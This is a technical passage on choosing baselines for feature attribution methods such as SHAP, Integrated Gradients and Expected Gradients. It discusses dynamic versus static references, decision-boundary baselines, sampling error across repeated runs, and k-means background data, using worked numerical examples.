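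I think a better argument for dynamic baselines is that a fixed reference can be irrelevant to the case being explained. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) considers people who want to reverse a decision such as a loan rejection. The usual SHAP background is the whole training set, or the part of it with a different label or prediction, so SHAP compares every rejected applicant with the same rows. It compares a customer who has a new account and no mortgage with, among others, homeowners who have banked there for years. The explanation may be correct but of little use, because the customer cannot become one of those people any time soon. Albini and colleagues would rather ask why the model rejected this customer when it accepted similar ones.

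Answering that question requires a different reference for each applicant, so attributions can't be compared between applicants. The applicant mostly doesn't need a shared reference, but a regulator does when checking whether income counts for more in one group's rejections than in another's.

### Whether a reference built from the input can represent absence

The maximum distance baseline avoids blindness, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that it no longer represents absence, because it keeps information about the original image. If pixels run from 0 to 1, each baseline pixel reveals whether the original pixel was above or below 0.5. A photographic negative keeps even more information, since you can recover the whole image from it.

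With this baseline, a grey pixel of 0.49 gets the baseline value 1, and a pixel of 0.51 gets 0. In a linear model with weight $w$, their attributions are $-0.51w$ and $+0.51w$, so one of two almost indistinguishable greys counts against the prediction and the other in favour of it. Izzo and colleagues also reject this baseline, arguing that its correlation with the data makes the explanations incoherent.

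The objection does not apply to all dynamic baselines. Uniform noise drawn afresh for each input is dynamic under Definition 1, but it contains no information about the input. It meets the criterion for absence because its distribution does not depend on the input, but it fails the criterion for comparability because the inputs do not share a reference. This is one reason to consider absence and comparability separately.

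Choi and colleagues accept that the baseline depends on the input, but they count a feature as absent when the model can no longer use it. Their method, UNI, takes one training step in reverse, changing the model's parameters so that it becomes less confident about the image being explained. It then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original model give the same predictions as the altered model gave for the unchanged image. The changed image is the baseline.

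Choi and colleagues also want the model's confidence to rise steadily along the path from baseline to input. Across six image classifiers, the average rank correlation between position on the path and confidence ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI, and from 0.28 to 0.88 for IG with its usual baseline. UNI's higher correlations may be partly due to its short path, since it keeps the baseline within a small fixed distance of the image.

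A person shown a UNI baseline would presumably still recognise the object, so UNI does not remove information in the everyday sense. Some blindness also remains, because any pixel the search leaves unchanged equals its baseline and gets zero attribution. Choi and colleagues say that UNI eliminates every outside assumption except the model's own bias. This seems too strong, since the user still chooses the size of the training step and the permitted distance, though the model does determine which pixels change.

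Researchers who test attribution methods face a similar choice when they replace pixels to see how much the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares replacement values by how much information they remove and how unnatural the resulting images are. It concludes that dynamic baselines are not yet trustworthy enough for these tests.

### The decision boundary: one point or many

Izzo and colleagues put the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided. A later group did the same but arrived at a different kind of baseline.

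Izzo and colleagues define the neutrality value, $\alpha$, as the output at which the user's decision changes. Their neutral baseline $b$ has the output $f(b)=\alpha$, so the attributions add up to $f(x)-\alpha$. For a loan application, this difference is how far the applicant is from the threshold.

To choose among the many inputs with the output $\alpha$, they use a condition they call fairness, which here means treating the features alike and has nothing to do with discrimination. For a network with a single layer, the fair baselines are

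$$b_j(p)=\begin{cases}C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j>0\\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if } \theta_j\le 0\end{cases}\qquad 0\le p\le 1,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the data falls. Every feature that raises the output is at the same percentile $p$, and every feature that lowers it is at the mirror-image percentile. At $p=0$ the output is as low as it can be, and it rises continuously to its maximum at $p=1$. It must therefore pass through $\alpha$ on the way. The search starts at $p=0$ and increases $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to $\alpha$.

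Suppose a model's log-odds of default are $3\times\text{debt}-\text{income}$, and both features are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Log-odds are a rescaled probability, equal to zero when the probability is 0.5. The fair baselines have a debt of $10p$ and an income of $10(1-p)$, so their log-odds are $40p-10$. This is zero at $p=0.25$, where debt is 2.5 and income is 7.5. The method is static because every applicant gets this same reference.

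In a deeper network, raising a feature can increase the output for some inputs and lower it for others, so there is no single order in which to search. Izzo and colleagues rewrite the network as many single-layer networks and work backwards from the output, finding a neutral point for each. With ten units per hidden layer, a network with two hidden layers needs 100 baselines, and one with three needs 1,000. The baseline is a set of reference points, each feeding a different copy of a hidden unit, but the set is still the same for every input.

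Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, instead look for the boundary point nearest to each input. They write that the earlier method was limited to single-layer networks, but Izzo and colleagues did extend it to deeper ones and test it on them, although the exponential growth in computation is a serious obstacle.

Their search works for two classes. It starts from a data point, picks a random example of the class that the model did *not* predict, and moves towards it. The fraction of the distance it moves equals the gap between the prediction and 0.5, so a prediction of 0.9 means moving 40% of the way. The search then checks the new prediction, picks a new random target from whichever class now has the lower predicted probability, and repeats until the prediction is 0.5. A further factor can shrink the steps over time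 to prevent endless loops. Morasso and colleagues prove that the steps never become exactly zero away from the boundary, but this doesn't prove that the search reaches the boundary, since the steps could shrink too quickly to get there.

Using real examples as targets keeps the search in regions where there are data. Many runs produce a collection of boundary points, and the closest one serves as the reference for each input. The method is therefore dynamic. It is also stochastic, because another collection may contain a different closest point.

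Morasso and colleagues want the closest boundary point so that the path to the input doesn't cross the boundary again. IG adds up gradients along the path, and these are large near the boundary, where the prediction changes quickly. If the path starts on the boundary and later crosses it again, the attributions also include large gradients from another part of the boundary, which may run in a different direction. A path from the nearest point cannot do this, since any crossing on the way would be a nearer boundary point. With a finite collection of points, the guarantee is only approximate. Morasso and colleagues call the attributions from a path with two crossings meaningless. These attributions still satisfy completeness, so it may be fairer to say that they include a part of the model that has little to do with this input.

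The loan example shows how different the two methods are. The table gives each attribution in the order debt, income.

| Applicant (debt, income) | Log-odds | Attributions against (2.5, 7.5) | Nearest boundary point | Attributions against that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | (7.5, 2.5) | (2, 6) | (9, 1) |
| (3, 1) | 8 | (1.5, 6.5) | (0.6, 1.8) | (7.2, 0.8) |
| (5, 9) | 6 | (7.5, −1.5) | (3.2, 9.6) | (5.4, 0.6) |

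The fixed reference distinguishes the applicants. The second applicant's main problem is a very low income, and the third applicant's high income counts in their favour. The nearest-point reference gives all three the same explanation, nine parts debt to one part income. This always happens in a linear model. The shortest way to the boundary is along the weights, so $x-b=t\,w$ for some number $t$, and

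$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-b_i)=t\,w_i^2.$$

The applicant's own values affect only $t$, the overall size, so the dynamic baseline gives an explanation that is less specific to the applicant than the static baseline does. If the boundary is curved, the proportions also vary between applicants, because they depend on the boundary's direction near the input.

The formula also explains why the attributions in the last column are all positive. In a linear model, the signs follow from how the baseline is constructed, so they are weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. Morasso and colleagues nonetheless present positive attributions as a sign of a good baseline, and report that distant boundary points gave mixed signs. All of the experiments used synthetic data, the most complex being 2,500 simulated brain images.

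The nearest point also depends on the units. If income ran from 0 to 100, its weight would be $-0.1$, and the ratio of debt's attribution to income's would rise from 9:1 to 900:1. The percentile method would give the same attributions. But because it sets each feature separately, it may produce a combination that hardly anyone has.

Despite these differences, the totals in the table are 10, 8 and 6 for both methods. The nearest-point baseline is dynamic, but the output is the same at every boundary point, so $f(b_x)-f(b_y)$ is zero. Totals can therefore be compared across inputs under a dynamic baseline if the output is the same at every baseline point, although the attributions to individual features still can't be.

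*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) extends the idea to many classes. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method changes the input step by step until the prediction is close to this reference, so the target is the same for all inputs but the end point is not. Completeness holds relative to that end point. The method attributes the raw score of one class, and equal probabilities require only that all the raw scores be equal, whatever their value. The raw score at the end point can therefore differ between inputs, so the attribution totals are not strictly comparable.

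### Adapting a shared collection to each input

Other methods start from a collection of references and select or weight them for each input. Weighted Integrated Gradients, which Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, introduced, modifies Expected Gradients, which averages IG over several baselines with equal weights. The weighted version computes

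$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,\mathrm{IG}_i\bigl(x,b^{(k)}\bigr),\qquad w_k(x)\propto\frac{1}{D_k(x)}.$$

$D_k$ is the number of pixels the program must mask to halve the model's score, starting with those that have the highest attributions against baseline $k$. If $D_k$ is 1,000 for one baseline and 3,000 for another, their weights are ¾ and ¼. The idea is that attributions against a better baseline rank the pixels the model relies on closer to the top.

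The attributions add up to $f(x)-\sum_k w_k(x)f(b^{(k)})$. Even if every image has the same collection of baselines, the weights differ, and so does the average output at the baselines. In the running example, the attributions of $x$ are $(7,-1)$ against $(0,4)$ and $(-3,9)$ against $(4,0)$. Weights of ¾ and ¼ give $(4.5,1.5)$, and the reverse gives $(-0.5,6.5)$, so changing the weights alone can change the sign of the first feature's attribution.

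In practice, the collection is not fully shared across inputs either. Its six baselines are black, white, the median of each colour channel in the image, the average colour of the image's four corners, and two images of uniform noise. Tran and colleagues correctly describe the first four as deterministic, but the median and the corner colour change with the image. Under Haug and colleagues' scheme, the collection therefore combines static, dynamic and stochastic baselines.

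Masking a pixel also requires a replacement value, so the algorithm takes a "neutral" value as an input. The method meant to choose the baseline therefore needs another baseline. The weights favour attributions that do well when pixels are masked, so it is not surprising that the method beats equal weighting on a deletion test. It also takes about 5.7 times as long, 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

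For tabular data, the collection is usually the training set, and the method selects the rows that resemble the input. Albini and colleagues' version, Counterfactual SHAP, uses the 100 nearest rows for which the model made the other decision. It measures distance in percentiles, so the units don't matter. Albini and colleagues also report whether the applicant's value is above or below the average of those rows, because two applicants can have similar attributions for the same feature when one needs to raise it and the other needs to lower it.

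To test this, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who changed their most important features in the suggested direction until the decision was reversed. On two sets of loan data and one of wine ratings, applicants more often needed a smaller change when they followed Counterfactual SHAP than when they followed SHAP with a static background. But Counterfactual SHAP also gave each applicant their own directions, while the static versions used one direction per feature for everyone, based on that feature's correlation with the outcome, so some of the advantage may come from the directions rather than the background.

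In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) choose similar rows without requiring a different prediction. Their models forecast a building's electricity use from the previous 48 hours, with ten features per hour, and flag an anomaly when the forecast is far off. For each anomaly, the background is the 100 most similar stretches of training data. The similarity measure gives more weight to features that matter more overall and compares the pattern of values rather than their level, so doubling every value in a row would not change its score. The search covers all the training data, so the background for one anomaly can include other anomalies.

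In one house, a model forecast 1.60 when the true value was 4.75. The explanation highlighted calendar features such as the month when the background rows were random, but recent consumption and the weather when they were similar to the row being explained. This change is expected, because similar rows tend to share that row's season and time of day, and the month can hardly explain a difference between two winter evenings, for example.

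Noorchenarboo and Grolinger present the method as a remedy for unstable explanations, since SHAP can give different results from one run to the next. They report that the method reduced variability by about 38% on average across five buildings and five explanation methods. But they measured variability as the spread of a feature's attributions across different *anomalies*, so a lower figure means that the explanations of different events became more alike.

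Some of that reduction would occur regardless of how good the explanations are. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight $w_i$ times its distance from the background average. If the background is the same for every input, the attributions vary as much as the feature does. If the background average moves halfway towards each input, every distance halves, and so does the spread of the attributions. Similar rows are chosen to be close to the input, so they should produce smaller and less varied attributions. This reduction does not show that the explanation identifies the cause of the anomaly.

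## Deterministic or stochastic: what repeated runs change

When a method draws its baseline at random, a second run on the same input can give a different explanation. Whether that difference is an error depends on what the user wanted to know. If a bank explains a rejection by comparing the applicant with one particular accepted customer, choosing a different customer changes the question. If the bank wants a comparison with accepted customers in general and uses one of them as a stand-in, the result is only an estimate that varies with which customer is drawn.

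Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use this separation to organise 24 algorithms. They classify each algorithm by how it removes features, which determines the quantity to be computed, and by how it approximates that quantity with a reasonable amount of computation. The baseline distribution is part of how features are removed, while the number of baselines drawn from it affects only the approximation.

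### Averaging attributions is not averaging baselines

For a baseline distribution $D$, the quantity sought is usually the averaged attribution, which a program estimates from $n$ draws:

$$\phi_i(x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(x,b)\bigr]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i\bigl(x,b^{(k)}\bigr).$$

For each set of features, SHAP averages the model's output over the background rows, then applies the Shapley formula once. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove that this gives the mean of the Shapley values computed with each row as the single baseline. The formula is a sum of output differences with fixed weights, so averaging over rows before or after applying it gives the same result. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, reach the same conclusion through the regression that SHAP uses to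 compute its values.

The running example, $x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,3)$ with background rows $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$, confirms this. If only the first feature has its input value, the outputs are $2\cdot4=8$ and $2\cdot0=0$, with an average of 4. If only the second does, they are $0$ and $12$, with an average of 6. The average is 0 when neither feature has joined and 6 when both have, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(4-0)+(6-6)\bigr]=2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(6-0)+(6-4)\bigr]=4.$$

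This is also the mean of the two single-row attributions, $(7,-1)$ and $(-3,9)$.

Averaging the rows first gives a different answer. The mean row is $(2,2)$, and the attributions against it are $(0,2)$. Even the total differs, because the model's output is 4 at the mean row but 0 at both of the actual rows. To see where the gap comes from, we can multiply out the formula for the first feature:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(x_1x_2+x_1b_2-x_2b_1-b_1b_2\bigr).$$

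Only the last term contains a product of two baseline values, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance. The second feature has the same last term, so for both features

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i(x,b)\bigr]=\phi_i\bigl(x,\mathbb{E}[b]\bigr)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Cov}(b_1,b_2).$$

The covariance here is $-4$, which adds 2 to each attribution and turns $(0,2)$ into $(2,4)$. High values of one feature tend to occur with low values of the other in the background rows, and the mean row doesn't preserve this relationship.

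Linear models contain no such products, so the two procedures agree for them, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out. For other models, the two readings of the expectation baseline give different results. The original version of DeepSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for neural networks, used the average input as its single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee changed the method to average attributions instead. On small photographs, averaging over 1,000 random training images gave dark pixels a large share of the credit, while a single black baseline did not.

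### Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) already contains an average, over positions on the line from the baseline to the input. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds the average over baselines and treats both as one expectation. The resulting method, Expected Gradients, is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\right].$$

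The program draws a baseline, usually a row of training data, and picks a random position $\alpha$ on the line between that baseline and the input. It computes a single gradient there, repeats the process many times, and averages the results.

In the running example, the gradient for the first feature is the current value of the second, which falls from 4 to 3 on the path from $(0,4)$ to the input. The first feature increases by 2 along this path, so a single draw gives a value between 6 and 8 instead of exactly 7. A draw from $(4,0)$ gives a value between $-6$ and 0 instead of exactly $-3$. The random position raises the standard deviation of a single draw only slightly, from 5 to about 5.2.

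Each baseline needs only one gradient. Using 500 gradients on a single random baseline gives a precise attribution for that baseline, but the result is still 7 or $-3$, while the average over baselines is 2. Averaging over 500 separate draws estimates that average with a typical error of about 0.2.

With a finite number of draws, the attributions from Expected Gradients add up only approximately to the prediction minus the average output over the baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that the sum converges more slowly than for IG with one baseline and the same number of samples. Users of IG often check this sum to decide whether they have used enough steps. The check is a poor measure of the error from drawing baselines, because $(7,-1)$ adds up to exactly 6, the correct total, but ranks the features in the wrong order.

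### How large the sampling error is

In the running example, each feature's attribution against one random row always differs from its average by 5. Its standard deviation is therefore 5, and the mean of $n$ independent draws has a standard error of $5/\sqrt n$. The average attributions are $(2,4)$, so the second feature should rank first, but the first ranks higher if more than 60% of the draws are the row $(0,4)$.

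| Draws | Standard error | Ranking reversed | Features tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 17% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |

A hundred draws are enough here because the two averages are far apart. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so features whose averages are half as far apart need four times as many draws for the same reliability. A model with many features of similar importance can therefore have precise attributions but an unreliable ranking.

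Merrick and Taly show that one run is enough to estimate the error. The averaged attribution is a mean of single-reference attributions, so their spread gives its standard error without further Shapley computations. Suppose seven of ten draws are $(0,4)$. The estimate is $(4,2)$, which ranks the two features in the wrong order, but the standard error is about 1.5. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate give an interval from about 1 to 7 for the first feature and from about $-1$ to 5 for the second. These intervals contain the correct values and overlap enough to show that the order is unreliable.

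This requires keeping the attributions for each row. A program that averages the outputs first, as SHAP does, returns only $(4,2)$. Merrick and Taly also derive an interval that covers the further error that arises when there are too many features to try every combination.

### Noise centred on the input can cancel the explanation

Drawing more baselines is not always an improvement. The Gaussian baseline adds noise to the input, so $b=x+\varepsilon$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. In a linear model, the attribution of feature $i$ is

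$$w_i(x_i-b_i)=-w_i\varepsilon_i,$$

which averages to zero whatever the weight. A feature that decides the whole prediction ends up with the same averaged attribution as one that the model ignores.

The same happens in the running example, where

$$\phi_1=-\tfrac12\varepsilon_1(6+\varepsilon_2),\qquad \phi_2=-\tfrac12\varepsilon_2(4+\varepsilon_1).$$

Because $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent with mean zero, both attributions average to zero.

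The general result is a new derivation rather than a published finding, but it uses a familiar tool. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, rewrite fourteen attribution methods as sums of Taylor terms. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the model at $x$ in the direction of feature $i$, and let $h_{ij}$ be its second derivatives. Up to second order, IG and the Shapley value both give

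$$\phi_i(x,x+\varepsilon)\approx-g_i\varepsilon_i-\tfrac12h_{ii}\varepsilon_i^2-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j .$$

The average of $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, and so is the average of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ for two different features. Only the squared term survives:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i]\approx-\tfrac12\sigma^2h_{ii}.$$

The averaged attribution therefore reflects the model's curvature (how quickly its slope changes), not its slope. For $f=x_1^2+10x_2$ and $\sigma=1$, the averaged attribution is $(-1,0)$ at every input. The second feature receives an attribution of zero, although raising it by 1 raises the output by 10.

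Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so they have curvature only at the kinks where the pieces meet. For the one-feature example $\max(0,x)$, completeness gives the averaged attribution directly. It is about $-0.4\sigma$ at the kink, $x=0$, and practically zero at $x=3\sigma$, where the output rises one for one with the feature.

Deng and colleagues recommend drawing the differences between input and baseline from a distribution with mean zero and averaging the results, so that no feature gets more credit just because its value is far from the baseline. This removes that bias, but if the noise is symmetric, it also cancels the slope's contribution to the attribution.

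Attribution maps made with Gaussian baselines can nevertheless look sensible, and sampling error may be part of the reason. For a linear model, averaging over $n$ baseline draws typically leaves an attribution of about $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt n$ for feature $i$. This noise tends to be larger for features with larger weights. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 draws, plots absolute values and sets the colour scale from the attributions themselves, which can make even small remaining attributions look bright.

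That article also keeps the noisy pixels within the valid range, so the noise doesn't cancel exactly when attributions are averaged. A white pixel's baseline can only be darker, by $0.8\sigma$ on average when $\sigma$ is small, and a black pixel's can only be lighter. In a linear model, the averaged attribution is therefore $0.8\sigma w_i$ for a white pixel, $-0.8\sigma w_i$ for a black pixel, and almost zero for a mid-grey pixel. The average thus depends partly on how close each pixel is to black or white.

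The article compares the Gaussian baseline with SmoothGrad, a method that adds noise to the image several times and averages the gradients. It calls the two quite similar when SmoothGrad multiplies each gradient by the noisy pixel value. Expected Gradients multiplies by the noise alone, so the two can give very different attributions. In a linear model, SmoothGrad's average is $w_ix_i$, the attribution against a baseline of zeros, while the average for the Gaussian baseline is zero.

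Taking the absolute value of each attribution before averaging prevents cancellation, but it changes what the average measures. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the average is about $0.8\sigma|w_i|$, which ranks features by how sensitive the model is to them and does not depend on the input. In the running example with the two background rows, the mean absolute attributions are $(5,5)$ instead of $(2,4)$. The second feature's larger contribution is no longer visible, and the attributions sum to 10 although the total to divide between the features is 6.

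### Repeated runs on credit, income and health data

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated runs. It used four data sets, covering German loan applicants, diabetes patients, incomes in Virginia, and credit-card and loan customers who might fall seriously behind on payments (Give Me Some Credit). The researchers trained five kinds of model, from decision trees to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials.

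They used separate random seeds for training the model and choosing the background rows. With the model fixed, they explained every test input five times, each with a different background seed, which gives ten pairs of runs per input to compare. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for the FT-Transformer when the background rows were a simple random sample.

| Data set | Rows | Features | Different top three | Different leading feature |
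|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |

In the German and diabetes data, the runs disagreed mostly about which features barely made the top three. Each input's leading feature, based on its average over the five runs, came first in 96–97% of individual runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70%. The five runs disagreed on the leading feature for about two thirds of customers there, so a customer who asked twice for the main reason behind a prediction could easily have got different answers.

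The top three features can change completely between runs. For one German applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, one run listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three, and another listed savings, the checking account and credit history. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another, with attributions between 0.004 and 0.084. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

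Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the attributions in each pair of explanations. Almost no pair exceeded their threshold, and they call the contrast with the rankings an illusion of stability. Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds. A pair counted as different by distance only if its attributions were about as far apart as two random ways of dividing the same total among the features, whereas one changed feature in the top three was enough for the rankings. The rankings were certainly unstable, but the 0% result for distance is weak evidence that the attributions were stable.

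Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. On Give Me Some Credit, however, feature rankings for several kinds of model varied as much or more when the prediction was confident. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this is because small attributions leave small gaps between features. Completeness makes this plausible, because it requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Only 6.7% of the customers in this dataset fell seriously behind, so suppose the average output is 0.07 and the model predicts 0.02 for one customer. The ten attributions must then add up to $-0.05$, and many of them will probably be so close together that a small error changes their order.

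Changing the model seed usually caused more disagreement than changing the background on the two small data sets, and less on the two large ones. This fits the idea that models trained on little data differ more from each other. But a retrained model may use the features differently, so a change in its explanation isn't necessarily an error. When the model is fixed, any disagreement must come from the explanation method.

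### The part played by coalition sampling

SHAP can sample coalitions as well as background rows. The Shapley formula needs the output for every coalition, meaning every set of features that have joined, and each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Herren and colleagues explain that the SHAP library starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and works inwards until it has too few evaluations left to cover a complete group, then samples from the rest. They show that for $p$ features, $2p$ coalitions are enough if no more than two features interact at a time. The sampling error therefore comes from interactions among three or more features.

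The results in the table come from Kernel SHAP, which was limited to 1,024 coalitions. That is enough to cover every coalition of 8 features (256) or 10 features (1,024), so on three of the data sets the choice of background rows should explain nearly all of the disagreement. The German data has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so its disagreement reflects both the choice of background rows and the sampling of coalitions.

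Results with the whole training set as background are consistent with this. Disagreement about the top three features fell to about zero on the diabetes data but remained at roughly 9–13% for the neural networks on the German data. Since every run used the same background rows, the remaining disagreement probably came from the sampling of coalitions. Hwang and colleagues could not remove it by fixing a seed, because the seed they passed to Kernel SHAP did not control that sampling.

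The problem is probably worse with many features. On heart recordings with 278 features, two runs disagreed about the leading feature in 34–38% of comparisons and about the top three in 78–84%. The limit of 1,024 coalitions was a tiny fraction of those possible, and each explanation could include only ten features, so we can infer little from these figures about the effect of the background alone.

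### Why k-means repeats well and can still be far off

K-means is a popular way to shrink a background data set. It groups similar rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations using 100 cluster centres changed very little between runs, then compared these explanations with ones using the full training set.

For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means, but only 6% with ordinary random samples. Across all five kinds of model, the k-means figure was between 78% and 90%. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because the outputs of some neural networks were not quite the same in the full-data runs.

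In the running example, k-means with one cluster finds the centre $(2,2)$ and gives attributions of $(0,2)$ on every run. These have no sampling error, but they differ from the full-data answer, $(2,4)$. K-means averages the rows within each cluster before they reach the model, so it loses the covariance inside the cluster, just as the mean row does for the whole data set. More clusters reduce this loss, and two clusters remove it here because the centres are the original rows. A decision tree may be especially vulnerable because its output jumps at thresholds, and a centre lies on only one side of a threshold even when its cluster has rows on both sides.

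The results also depend on how the cluster centres are rounded and weighted. Hwang and colleagues rounded each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in the data, so a centre could have a combination of values that no customer has. Kernel SHAP weighted each centre by the size of its cluster, but Permutation SHAP, the other version they tested, weighted all centres equally. With equal weights, a cluster of ten customers counts as much as a cluster of a thousand, so the result can be wrong even for a linear model.

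Hwang and colleagues note that k-means has a different target, because compressing the background changes the baseline distribution. That is fine for someone who wants a comparison with 100 representative profiles. But most people use k-means to save time and presumably still want the full-data answer. For them, the difference between the k-means result and that answer is an error that repeated runs cannot reveal.

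Chen, Lundberg and Lee use k-means for another purpose. They group people of similar age and sex, then use the actual members of one group as the background, which deliberately changes the comparison. In a mortality model, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population mostly emphasized his age and sex. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. Drawing more rows from the general population would not have produced this second explanation.

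### What larger and better-chosen backgrounds buy

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested different background sizes on a neural network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each size and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients. As the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the attributions fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 271 to 24 for systolic blood pressure, roughly the tenfold drop expected from sampling theory.

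The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution over all patients and split each ranking into quarters. A score for how closely two runs agreed on which variables belonged in each quarter rose from 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter score for whether neighbouring variables appeared in the same order rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The ranking was least stable in the middle and most stable at the bottom.

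The ranking changed between runs even though it was based on more than 13,000 patients. All patients in a run shared one background, so an unusual sample could push many of their attributions in the same direction, and averaging over patients would not necessarily remove that error.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that increasing the background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the FT-Transformer's top three features from 49% to 19%. Using sixteen times as many rows cut the standard error to a quarter, but some pairs of features have attributions so close that even this is not enough to separate them. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. With 100 rows, one run over the 9,000 test customers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so 1,600 rows would take about 16 days.

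Choosing the same number of rows more carefully takes less computation than using more rows. If ten draws in the running example always include each row five times, the answer is exactly $(2,4)$. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) describes a similar approach for real data, which reduces $n$ points to about $\sqrt n$ while keeping averages over them almost as accurate. It would reduce 10,000 rows to 100 with an error on the order of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, ignoring slowly growing factors, whereas 100 random rows have an error on the order of 0.1. The guarantee requires functions that are smooth in a particular sense, so it does not cover decision trees.

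In tests by Hwang and colleagues, a method based on kernel thinning helped less than this calculation suggests. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the FT-Transformer's leading feature from 43% to 32%. On the German and diabetes data, it did slightly worse than random sampling. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features it produced differed from the full-data result in 16% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

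They also tried sampling 20 rows from each fifth of the model's predictions. This should make the average output, and therefore the total of the attributions, vary less between runs, but the way that total is divided among the features may not become more stable. In the running example, both background rows have an output of 0, so sorting by prediction could not distinguish them.

### Fixing the seed

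Fixing the random seed makes any of these methods repeatable, and therefore deterministic under Definition 2. An auditor can then reproduce the exact numbers, and a developer comparing two versions of a model can use the same background rows for both, so some of the sampling error cancels in the difference.

The sampling error in a single explanation does not change, however. With ten draws in the running example, about 17% of seeds reverse the ranking. If the user happens to fix one of those seeds, every later run returns the same wrong order, and the agreement between runs may look like evidence that the order is right. A bank could even try several seeds, keep the one whose explanation avoids an awkward feature, and truthfully say that anyone can reproduce the result.

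The repeatability is also easily lost. A seed typically selects rows by their position in the table, so sorting the table differently or adding one customer can change the sample. If the explanation then changes noticeably, it depended on an arbitrary choice. Running the method with several seeds before fixing one can reveal this dependence. In the Give Me Some Credit experiment, two seeds gave different top-three lists in about one in five comparisons, even with 1,600 background rows.

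## Other ways to classify baselines

Several other classifications sort baselines by what they compare the input with, so they group baselines differently. For example, a row of zeros and a row of averages are both static and deterministic, but they give different comparisons. Fixing the seed of a stochastic method makes it deterministic without changing the comparison.

### How a method fills in absent features

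Sundararajan and Najmi sort Shapley methods by their value function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are present. They compare three versions:

$$\text{single baseline: } v(S)=f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})$$

$$\text{random baseline: } v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

$$\text{conditional: } v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The single version takes the absent features from one baseline. The random version takes them from many baselines and averages the outputs, which gives the averaged attribution. The conditional version averages only over data that match the input on the present features. For example, if a patient's weight is present and their body mass index (BMI) is absent, the BMI values come only from people of that weight.

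The single version is roughly "deterministic" and the random version roughly "stochastic", but a program can also pick its single baseline at random, or average over the full data set instead of sampling from it.

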